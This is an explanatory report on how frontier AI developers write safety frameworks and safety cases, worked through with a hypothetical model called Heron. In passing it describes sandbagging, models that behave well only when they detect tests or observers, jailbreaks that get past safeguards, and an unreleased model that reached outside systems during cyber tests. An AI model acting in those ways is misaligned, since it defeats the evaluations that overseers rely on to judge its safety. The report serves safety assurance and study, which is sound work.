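# How AI developers commit to safety and try to show that their systems will not cause serious harm

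## What developers promise, and the documents in which they try to keep the promise

Frontier developers are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek compete with them. Since 2023, several of these companies have published policies on how they will keep their models from causing serious harm, meaning harm on the scale of mass casualties or a lasting loss of human control over AI. In most of these policies, the company promises in some form to hold a model back until it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

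Definitions of frontier AI differ. Sixteen companies that signed voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024 defined it as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so the boundary moves as models improve. California's statute uses a fixed threshold. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million.

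### The harms the promises concern

The bar for serious harm is high. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Fraud, bad medical advice, and a chatbot encouraging someone to hurt themselves all fall below that bar, so a developer could keep its promise about serious harm and still sell a product that injures people. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company also handles political persuasion outside the framework, through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

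Developers organise their work around threat models, which are specific accounts of how a system could lead to harm, by whose action and through which steps. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the twelve published policies and found three threat models more often than any others. In one, a model helps someone build a biological weapon. In another, it automates cyberattacks, for instance on critical infrastructure. In the third, automated AI research, a model does the work of expert researchers and speeds up AI development.

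OpenAI includes automated research on that list because of the harm it could cause indirectly. If research speeds up, new abilities and new risks could appear faster than the company can oversee them, and people might lose control of the system.

Beyond those three, the companies cover different risks. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or actions its developer did not intend. Naver and xAI list loss of control. Cohere's policy covers malware and discriminatory outputs, which are closer to ordinary product safety. Each company decides for itself how capable a model must be before the danger counts as serious. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), they have done this ad hoc and with limited justification.

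### Two promises

Developers make two promises that are easy to confuse. The first is to put safety ahead of speed or revenue when they conflict. The second is to show that a model is safe enough before using or releasing it.

Two delays in the second half of 2026 give some evidence of developers' priorities. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal cyber tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites early signs that its upcoming model Astra might meet the highest cyber danger level in the company's framework as another reason for caution. Anthropic later moved the start of training for its next model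 from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks is a lot in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

A delay of this kind is evidence about the company, but it does not show whether the model eventually released is safe. A developer could wait six months and then release a dangerous model in good faith, or it could have a sound argument that its model is safe and release it on schedule, giving up nothing.

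Competition puts pressure on both promises. OpenAI may relax its requirements for what counts as "safe enough" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it undertakes to first confirm that the risk landscape has really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. On priorities, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

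### Who holds the evidence

Most of the evidence is inside the company, which makes the proof hard for outsiders to check. The developer usually has the only copy of the model from before its safety training, along with the training records and the logs of how its own staff use it. If the model is closed, the developer also keeps the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. The public can question the finished product, but its safeguards are already in place, so its answers reveal little about what the model could do without them. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of the main international scientific review of AI risk, lists developers' proprietary control over key information among the obstacles to managing risk.

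Outsiders do get access to AI companies' systems, on terms the companies accept. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside AI companies, relied on the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its published summary opens with a statement about what METR had redacted. Under an executive order of June 2026, the US government asks companies to voluntarily give it access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The testing framework was still confidential that September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and neither side has to publish the results or confirm that a review took place.

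The developer knows the most about a model's dangers and also earns money from releasing it. That is the main reason to want the developer's reasoning in writing, where other people can examine it.

### How the practice arose

METR proposed the idea of such a policy in 2023. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September that year. The British government was about to host an AI safety summit and had encouraged developers to publish their safety policies beforehand, as its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* records. OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own policy in May 2024.

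The Frontier AI Safety Commitments turned the practice of a few companies into a general expectation. The British and South Korean governments announced them at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024 with sixteen signatories, and four more companies have joined since. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists eight commitments. The signatories promise to assess the risks of their models across the whole life cycle and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated. They must explain how they chose the thresholds and how they will keep risk below them. If they cannot keep risk below the thresholds, "in the extreme" they will not develop or deploy the model. Each signatory also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France.

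The commitments are voluntary and leave the company a lot of room. The company sets its own risk threshold, with input from governments "as appropriate", and assesses for itself whether the remaining risk stays below it. It must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in the assessment.

The deadline still had an effect. Seven of the twelve developers listed in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) have a first framework dated February 2025, the month of the French summit. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least twelve companies with frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The number has barely changed since then. In September 2026, Zhu found twelve: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

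Six of the original sixteen signatories are missing from that list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). DeepSeek and Alibaba, which were not among the sixteen, have published no framework either, according to the Future of Life Institute.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Companies give these policies different titles, including Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework and Frontier Safety Framework. METR identified nine common elements and counted how many of twelve of these policies contained each.

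| Element | What the developer sets out | Policies, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards | 9 |
| Security of model weights | Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Measures against misuse of a model in service | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will stop a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building | 8 |
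| Full elicitation | Tests that do not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it tests | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight | 12 |
| Updates | How it revises the policy | 12 |

All twelve developers promise mitigations, oversight and updates. Fewer commit to when they would stop or how hard they would look for danger, the points most likely to prevent a release. The counts also record only whether a framework includes an element. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a scoring exercise from the same month, was harsher about the content. It concludes that the commitments are too vague for a reader to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it has kept its word. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54%, three times the median. Six of the twelve developers have revised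 their frameworks since METR's count. California and the European Union now regulate such documents, and OpenAI (2026) has published a separate compliance framework.

### One model, from framework to system card

In principle, a developer chooses a claim about a model's safety, builds an argument for it and gathers evidence. Outsiders then review the result, somebody decides whether to release the model, and checking continues afterwards. In practice these stages overlap, and the documents do not match them neatly. To see how, suppose a developer is training a model called Heron.

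The safety framework exists before Heron does, and it applies to every model the company builds. For each threat model it sets a capability threshold. One of OpenAI's real thresholds will do as an example: a model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known threat. A model at that level needs tighter security, and it needs strong safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. (A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits harm from a capable model, such as refusal training, filters, access limits or monitoring.)

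The company's staff test Heron during training and again before release. They have to work at elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability, because a lazy test makes a model look weaker than it is. They also have to watch for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model. Suppose that Heron falls well short of the threshold for automated AI research but crosses the one for biology. The developer now needs different arguments for different risks:

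- For AI research it can offer an inability argument: Heron is safe in this respect because it cannot do the dangerous thing, even with no safeguards.
- For biology it has to show that the safeguards hold and that the residual risk, the risk left after counting them, is acceptable. It may add that the marginal risk is small, if systems already on the market give a novice much the same help.
- Neither of these covers harm that Heron might do of its own accord, so misalignment needs an argument of its own.

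A safety case combines such arguments into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Developers have borrowed the form from older hazardous industries. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at what is now the UK AI Security Institute, divides a safety case into a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument that links the two. People tend to leave out the linking argument. For example, a low score on a biology test is evidence, but somebody still has to explain why it means that Heron could not help a novice in a real laboratory.

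In the process that Buhl and colleagues sketch, a writer sends the safety case to a red team, which looks for flaws, and then to a decision-maker. Either can send it back. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. Even the wording of the top-level claim is an open problem. Developers have started anyway, and OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases.

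By this time Heron may well be in use inside the company. Internal deployment often comes before any public release, and it has its own risks, since an internal model may have access to valuable code and computers. OpenAI separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, so releasing a model involves several decisions. Under its 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation about deployment, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the outcome.

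If the answer is yes, the developer releases Heron with a system card, a report that describes the model's tests, results and safeguards. Some months later, the developer covers Heron again in a risk report, a periodic document that judges the overall risk from all its models. Anthropic (2026) introduced risk reports in version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the commentator thezvi, says the reports are due every three to six months and are meant to be candid about overall risk, including the risk from models that are dangerous in absolute terms but add little to the risk from what competitors already sell.

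These documents can be distinguished by how they can fail. A system card fails if it omits or misreports a test. A safety case can report every test accurately and still fail because its conclusion does not follow from the results. A risk report can fail even if the company has a decent case for each model, for example because all the cases rely on one monitoring system that does not work. In practice, the labels are used more loosely. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic published a "Sabotage Risk Report" on a single model, Claude Opus 4.6.

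Heron's developer still needs the safety case after release. Suppose that a month later someone posts a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the safeguards. In a similar example from Buhl and colleagues, the response team goes back to the safety case to see whether it anticipated such an attack and whether the existing safeguards are enough. If the case assumed that no such prompt would get through, the developer can no longer justify calling Heron safe enough. It then has to repair the safeguards or restrict the model until it can.

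## Choosing the claim: what "cannot cause serious harm" can mean

Heron's developer has to decide what it is claiming before it can argue that the model is safe enough. "Heron cannot cause serious harm" could mean that nobody will ever do serious harm with it, or that the company's testers tried to for a month and failed. Readers are likely to assume the first meaning, but the evidence usually comes much closer to supporting the second. Several claims fall between these two, and they need different evidence.

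| Claim, from strongest to weakest | Evidence it would need | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm is impossible | Knowledge of every input, user and setting, now and later | One counterexample |
| Serious harm is impossible within a formal model of the world | The model, a precise definition of harm, and a proof that a computer can check | A mismatch between the model and the world |
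| The residual risk is below a stated number | A probability for each route to harm, with its uncertainty | A route nobody thought of, or a bad estimate |
| The risk is as low as reasonably practicable | A list of further safeguards, with the cost and effect of each | An affordable safeguard that the developer left out |
| The system adds little marginal risk | A comparison with what people can already do without it | A wrong or outdated baseline |
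| Testing found no problem | The test records | A better test |

The ranking is rough, because a developer could take every practicable precaution and still have a very dangerous system, and a proof that rests on unrealistic assumptions may be worth less than a careful estimate. Nobody can establish the top claim for a general-purpose model, because people can type anything into it and combine its answers with anything else they have.

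### Proof within a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of sufficiently risky AI should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. About a quarter of the bridges that engineers built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, they note, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They want a comparable change for AI, and their approach has three components:

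- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and how uncertain that description is.
- The safety specification defines, in the terms of the world model, which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks the AI, or each of its outputs, against the specification. It produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure.

One of their examples is screening DNA sequences before synthesis. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxins. An AI checks each sequence and must verify that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit. More generally, the approach allows an AI to remain a black box, as long as the verifier can show that its outputs meet the specification.

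Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would give if it worked. For world models, level 0 is no model, level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, level 3 is a model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model verified against the laws of physics. For verifiers, which go up to level 10, ad hoc testing is level 1 and a strong guarantee needs at least level 8, where the tester knows how much of the space of possibilities is still unchecked. Most of what developers do today is near the bottom of these scales.

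Critics mostly question whether the model used in a proof matches the world. The essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* cites the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to show that the lander's software would not fail because of bugs in its own code. The proof did not cover the landing itself, which a defective transistor could still have ruined. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only around 20% of the risk. Biology is harder to model than a landing. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Even with a valid proof, a buyer would have to establish that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof.

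The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, by the maintainer of a popular software-testing library, makes the same objection more generally. A developer with a world model and a proof still has to persuade people that the world model is accurate. The speaker would rather developers put that effort directly into threat modelling.

The specification can also be wrong, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. "Harm" is vague, and a measurable proxy that tracks it well in ordinary conditions may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for the proxy, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. To specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone would have to model who follows the advice and what happens to them.

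Their main reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. A guarantee proved for n steps then holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a plan of 10,000 steps, this lower bound is about 99% if ε is one in a million and about 37% if ε is one in 10,000. So an imperfect model can still support a useful guarantee, but only if somebody can estimate ε, which requires observing the real world.

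They also reply that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a regulator can at least see and dispute the assumptions in a world model. This is probably their best point. Their third reply is weaker. They argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. But the AI's model of the world could be accurate and still unreadable to people, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy and interpretability may conflict.

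They suggest starting with narrow specifications, such as that a DNA synthesiser provably cannot make certain pathogens. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* complains that the essay ignores such modest goals and instead attacks the idea of proving arbitrary DNA harmless. The complaint is partly fair, but the 2024 proposal also includes the more ambitious kind of DNA screening among its examples.

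The British research agency ARIA has funded this work since 2024, in a programme that Dalrymple led at first. The original hope was to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme now builds verification tools for software, hardware and infrastructure. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple names a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a first demonstration. Progress in AI is making proofs much easier to find. Ammann writes, much as the critics had, that trust then comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check.

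For now, formal proof can support parts of a safety case, such as the claim that containment software works as designed, but not the claim that a frontier model will behave well. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that the methods of the time could not give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

### Putting a number on the risk

A developer that cannot prove safety might still show that the risk is below some number. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) give illustrative thresholds: 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of human control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that becomes a major threat to democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. They would leave the real figures to regulators.

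These thresholds lack a unit, such as per model or per year. If the limit is 1 in 100,000 per model and the industry releases 100 models, the combined risk could approach 1 in 1,000. Older industries are more careful about this. Wasil and colleagues cite the American rule that a reactor design must keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. They also point out that another nuclear figure, 0.1% for deaths from reactor accidents, is a share of certain other risks the public already runs, not a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a fuller kind of limit, a societal risk curve, which gives the acceptable yearly frequency for harmful events of each size.

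Having chosen a number, the developer needs evidence for it. The obvious evidence is a long run of tests without a failure, and how much such a run proves is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a model fails with probability p on each use, and that testers run n independent tests that are representative of real use. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is only 5%:

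(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or up to 1,000 failures in a million uses. The rate might also be zero, but the testers cannot tell which from these results. To show a rate below 1 in a million at the same confidence, they would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

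This is manageable for common harms. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses the example of AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 prompts. A clean result puts the failure rate below roughly 1 in 170. Kaur also asks how much such a result should change someone's mind. Someone who thinks a model is equally likely to fail once in 100 prompts or once in 200 should, after 520 clean prompts, put the chance of the worse rate at about 7%. If the two rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result only lowers the chance of the worse one from 50% to about 44%.

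As a harm gets rarer, a benchmark of fixed size comes to provide almost no evidence of safety. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 clean tests cannot halve the odds of the worse hypothesis once the rate in question falls below about 1 in 70,000. Nobody knows whether the rates for weapons-related harms are that low. Kaur argues that if they are, developers should stop enlarging benchmarks for those harms and find another kind of evidence.

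One option is to use better attacks. If a team of attackers can break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones, one failure against Heron provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in Kaur's comparison. If the team can break 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, its failure provides no evidence. Developers tend to report the percentage of attacks that succeeded, but readers can't tell from that which kind of team they had.

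The other option is to combine safeguards. If two filters each miss 1 dangerous request in 1,000, and they miss independently, both will miss only 1 in a million. The developer can then test each filter a few thousand times instead of testing the pair 3 million times. This works only if the misses are independent. If one trick gets past both filters, the combined miss rate could be close to 1 in 1,000.

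### Why attackers and changing use break the calculation

The 3/n rule requires independent and representative tests, which are hard to get for the harms that safety frameworks cover. If a company writes 100 prompts and rewords each of them 30 times, it has 3,000 tests, but they may provide closer to 100 tests' worth of evidence. The problem is worse if the model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, because the clean results then all have the same cause, and further tests of the same kind add little evidence.

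Attackers make the tests unrepresentative of real use. Suppose that one prompt in ten million gets past Heron's safeguards. Random testing would almost certainly miss it, and the average failure rate would look excellent. But attackers search for prompts that work, and anyone who finds this one can use it every time and post it online. The failure rate then rises to near certainty for the people the developer worries about most. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that testers evaluated ChatGPT for several months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

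Ordinary use changes too. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that completes a million test miles safely. If other drivers get used to such cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them, the test miles no longer represent conditions on the road. This problem arises more often with AI models, because companies keep connecting them to new tools and people keep finding new uses for them.

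An agent, meaning a model that acts over many steps, can also try again after failing. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out what can then be concluded from tests in which the agent never succeeds. They consider a dangerous task with four stages and suppose that the agent has failed all ten tests at each stage. The developer wants to claim, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the test results support this claim for up to 169 attempts, by the paper's simpler bound. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support it for only 10 attempts.

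If a task has k stages and an agent has a small probability p of passing each one, its chance of completing the task in B attempts is about B × p^k if failures erase all progress, and about (Bp)^k / k! if progress survives. For four stages, a pass rate of 1 in 1,000 and 100 attempts, the chance is about 1 in 10 billion if progress is erased and 4 in a million if it survives. Both figures assume that the agent does no better in the real world than it did from the prepared starting points in the tests, and the tests cannot check this assumption.

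### Claims that compare

Two claims in the table do not require an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. One, "as low as reasonably practicable", comes from British health and safety law. Whoever runs a hazardous operation must keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. A frontier developer's evidence would be a list of the safeguards it considered, with reasons for each one it rejected. Outsiders can check such a list, unlike most estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe. But nobody yet knows how to make models fully robust to attack, so a developer that meets the standard could still leave a lot of risk. British regulators limit how much risk the standard can leave by also setting a ceiling above which a risk is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce.

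Marginal risk is the risk a system adds compared with a world without it, while absolute risk is the risk the system poses in its own right, whatever else is on the market. The two can differ greatly. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of a certain attack is 1% in a world without AI and 5% once any capable model is available, and that five companies sell such models. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds almost nothing to the risk, because an attacker could use one of the other four, but the chance of an attack is still 5%.

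The argument therefore depends on the choice of baseline. Some thresholds use a fixed date. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from the tools of 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bases its threshold on whether a model could replace scarce weapons experts in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. With a fixed baseline, a dangerous ability still counts as dangerous even when every company sells models that have it.

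Both companies bring other developers' models into the assessment at a later stage. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from those models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic may rely partly on a marginal argument when it decides to go ahead. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, must approve the risk report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

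### Who has to prove it

With evidence this limited, a decision can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose nobody can tell whether Heron would help somebody build a weapon. Heron goes on sale if a regulator has to prove that it is dangerous, but not if the developer has to prove that it is safe.

The policy paper *Taking control* (2023) proposed prohibiting AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer has affirmative evidence of safety. Wasil and colleagues developed the idea in 2024 under the name "affirmative safety". In their scheme, regulators choose the categories of risk and the acceptable level for each, and the developer must show that its activities stay below those levels. The evidence would cover the model's outputs, internal workings and training, as well as the company's security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies.

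One of their suggested tests shows how demanding this could be. The developer receives a set of models that behave identically on the inputs in question. Some of them follow instructions only when they believe somebody is watching, and the developer has to identify those by examining the models' internal workings. A developer that could do this reliably would have much better grounds for trusting its own model than good behaviour alone provides.

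*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also makes developers responsible for demonstrating safety, and adds that governments need to build the capacity to check developers' claims. The talk *Provably Safe AI* goes further, proposing, by analogy with drugs, that artificial general intelligence be illegal unless it comes with quantitative safety bounds.

The obvious objection is that nobody knows how to meet such a standard, so it would be a ban in practice. *Taking control* concedes that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". Supporters of the standard can also accept that it would be a ban, at least for the largest systems, and say that development should wait until somebody knows how to meet it. Whether that is reasonable depends on how dangerous one thinks the systems are, what would be lost by a delay, and whether less careful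 developers would wait too. The drug analogy does not settle this, because drug companies have an established way to meet their burden of proof, the clinical trial, and AI developers have no equivalent yet.

### The wording in force

The leading companies have accepted some of the burden of proof, in terms they chose themselves. Anthropic says, for example, that once a model could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic does not define "strong" or attach a number to "significantly". It explains that it cannot yet specify which tests and safeguards future models will need. It admits that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good argument, and would prefer third parties to decide which arguments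 are adequate. The standard is also part of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following on its own.

In its risk reports, Anthropic has to assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, but its policy sets no scale for this. The company has described the risk with words such as "very low" and "low". Engineers also use words for risk, but they define them with numbers. In the standard for electronic safety systems that Wasil and colleagues describe, a "frequent" failure has a more than 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a year, and an "incredible" one has a less than 1 in 10 million chance. If Anthropic changes a rating from "very low" to "low", readers can tell that it considers the risk higher, but not whether it thinks the risk has doubled or grown a hundredfold.

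OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Minimising a risk ordinarily means reducing it as far as possible, but "sufficiently" lets the company decide when to stop. The phrase resembles "as low as reasonably practicable", without the legal test of cost. OpenAI is more specific about the evidence it requires. Its staff must identify the plausible ways the harm could occur, match each with safeguards, and decide how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level it must reach. A reviewer can check whether these steps were followed, but OpenAI states no figure for the risk that may remain once every safeguard has reached its level.

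The companies also differ in how they treat benefits. Anthropic's risk reports must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and why. OpenAI's list of factors for judging whether safeguards are sufficient does not include benefits. There is a good case for counting them, since a model that speeds up medical research could save many lives, and regulators approve drugs with serious side effects when the benefits outweigh them. But benefits do not make a model less dangerous, so a developer that relies on them is claiming that the risk is worth taking, not that its model cannot cause serious harm.

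That is a judgement on behalf of other people, many of whom would share the danger and may gain little. It is also hard for a company to make impartially. When Anthropic relies on a marginal-risk argument, the benefits it has to discuss include its own mission and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. A company that believes the world is better off with it at the frontier could use that belief to justify a great deal of risk.

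## Building the safety case: claims, arguments and evidence

For about sixty years, British regulators have required the operators of dangerous plants to write safety cases, and most knowledge of what makes a safety case good or bad comes from those industries.

*Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) traces the requirement for a safety case to the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, under which every nuclear plant needs a licence. A standard condition of the licence is that the operator keeps an adequate safety case. Accidents then spread the practice to other industries. An explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 people in 1974, and there was an environmental disaster at Seveso in Italy in 1976. By 1984 Britain required manufacturers that handled dangerous substances to write safety reports. The practice spread to the offshore oil industry after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 men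 in 1988, and to the railways in 1994.

Older safety law often prescribed specific precautions, such as who must inspect a power press and when. With a safety case, the regulator sets a goal and the operator explains how it will meet that goal, because the operator creates the risk and knows the plant best. This differs from self-regulation because, in the regimes Wilkinson describes, an independent regulator can prohibit the activity, and once it has accepted a case, it is an offence to run the plant in any way other than the case describes.

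Wilkinson thinks the main benefit of a safety case comes from preparing it. While writing its safety case, one offshore operator discovered that long stretches of pressure-relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and it spent about £6 million fixing this.

Safety cases suit AI in one respect, because nobody can write detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the approach to catastrophic risks from AI, and the UK AI Security Institute made it a research programme the same year.

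### The steps

Heron's developer starts by specifying the system, its use and its setting. Clymer and colleagues count the software and people around the model as part of the system, which for Heron means the filters, the monitoring and the staff who review flagged conversations. The setting includes who has access and how long the safety case should hold. A safety case for Heron as an online service does not cover a stolen copy of Heron.

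The next step is to state the top claim, including a limit on risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 1 in 10 million probability per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Clymer and colleagues' example is 0.1% over the whole period of deployment. For a one-year deployment, the second limit is 10,000 times higher than the first, a sign of how little agreement there is. Heron's developer adopts the stricter limit.

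The developer then splits the top claim by threat model, because testers can check whether Heron helps with a particular weapon but have no test for catastrophe in general. The developer now also needs evidence that the list of threat models leaves out nothing important. It supports each smaller claim with its own argument and evidence, and writes down every assumption behind the claim.

Somebody then has to look for defeaters, facts that would undo a step in the argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists one that applies to many inability arguments. Developers often judge a model's ability by comparing it with a human's, but an AI might use strategies that no human would, so the comparison could understate the risk. This defeater would invalidate a case that relied on inability alone, but it weakens the paper's case less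 because that case relies mainly on safeguards.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why the team raised each defeater, what it assumed and how severe the effect would be. This record matters most when the team dismisses a defeater, because it lets a reviewer check the reasoning.

Finally, the developer states how confident it is in the case and what would require reopening it. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps), and for some further training. Once these allowances run out, the developer must write a new case. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, similarly requires nuclear operators to arrange periodic reviews of their safety cases.

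### Two notations and a small case

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree, with the top claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. According to Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, researchers at the University of York developed one common notation, goal structuring notation (GSN), and the consultancy Adelard developed the other, claims-arguments-evidence (CAE). Both groups built on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal logic. The parts correspond closely:

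| Role in the case | CAE | GSN |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that is true or false | Claim | Goal (rectangle) |
| The reason why the support is enough | Argument | Strategy (parallelogram) |
| Test results, reports and other data | Evidence | Solution (circle) |

GSN also has symbols for context and assumptions. Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute list the choice of notation for frontier AI among the open problems. For a short case an indented list works just as well. Here is one for Heron, in CAE terms:

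- **Scope:** Heron, sold as an online service to account holders for one year, with filters and monitoring switched on.
- **Top claim:** During that year, the probability that Heron causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below 1 in 10 million.
- **Argument:** Claim 1 identifies the plausible routes to such an event, and claims 2 to 5 deal with one route each.
  - **Claim 1:** The only plausible routes are biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and harm that Heron does of its own accord.
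    - Argument: Several groups of specialists looked for other routes separately and found none.
    - Evidence: The risk identification report and the specialists' reviews.
    - Possible defeater: An incident at another company that fits none of the four.
  - **Claim 2:** Heron's safeguards prevent users from getting meaningful help with a biological weapon.
    - Argument: Attackers with more skill and time than the likely users failed to get such help.
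    - Evidence: Records of their attempts.
    - Possible defeater: A jailbreak that anyone can copy.
  - **Claim 3:** Heron cannot give meaningful help with a cyberattack on this scale.
    - Argument: Such an attack requires skills that Heron lacks even after training on them.
    - Evidence: Test results before and after that training.
    - Possible defeater: New scaffolding that makes up for the missing skills.
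  - **Claim 4:** Heron cannot automate AI research.
    - Argument: Heron fails at tasks much easier than real research, which leaves a margin of safety.
    - Evidence: Results on research tasks of increasing difficulty.
    - Possible defeater: Signs that Heron underperformed on purpose.
  - **Claim 5:** Heron will not try to cause such an event of its own accord.
    - Argument: Heron behaves as intended across a wide range of situations, including ones it cannot tell from real use.
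    - Evidence: Results of behavioural tests.
    - Possible defeater: Signs that Heron recognises the tests.
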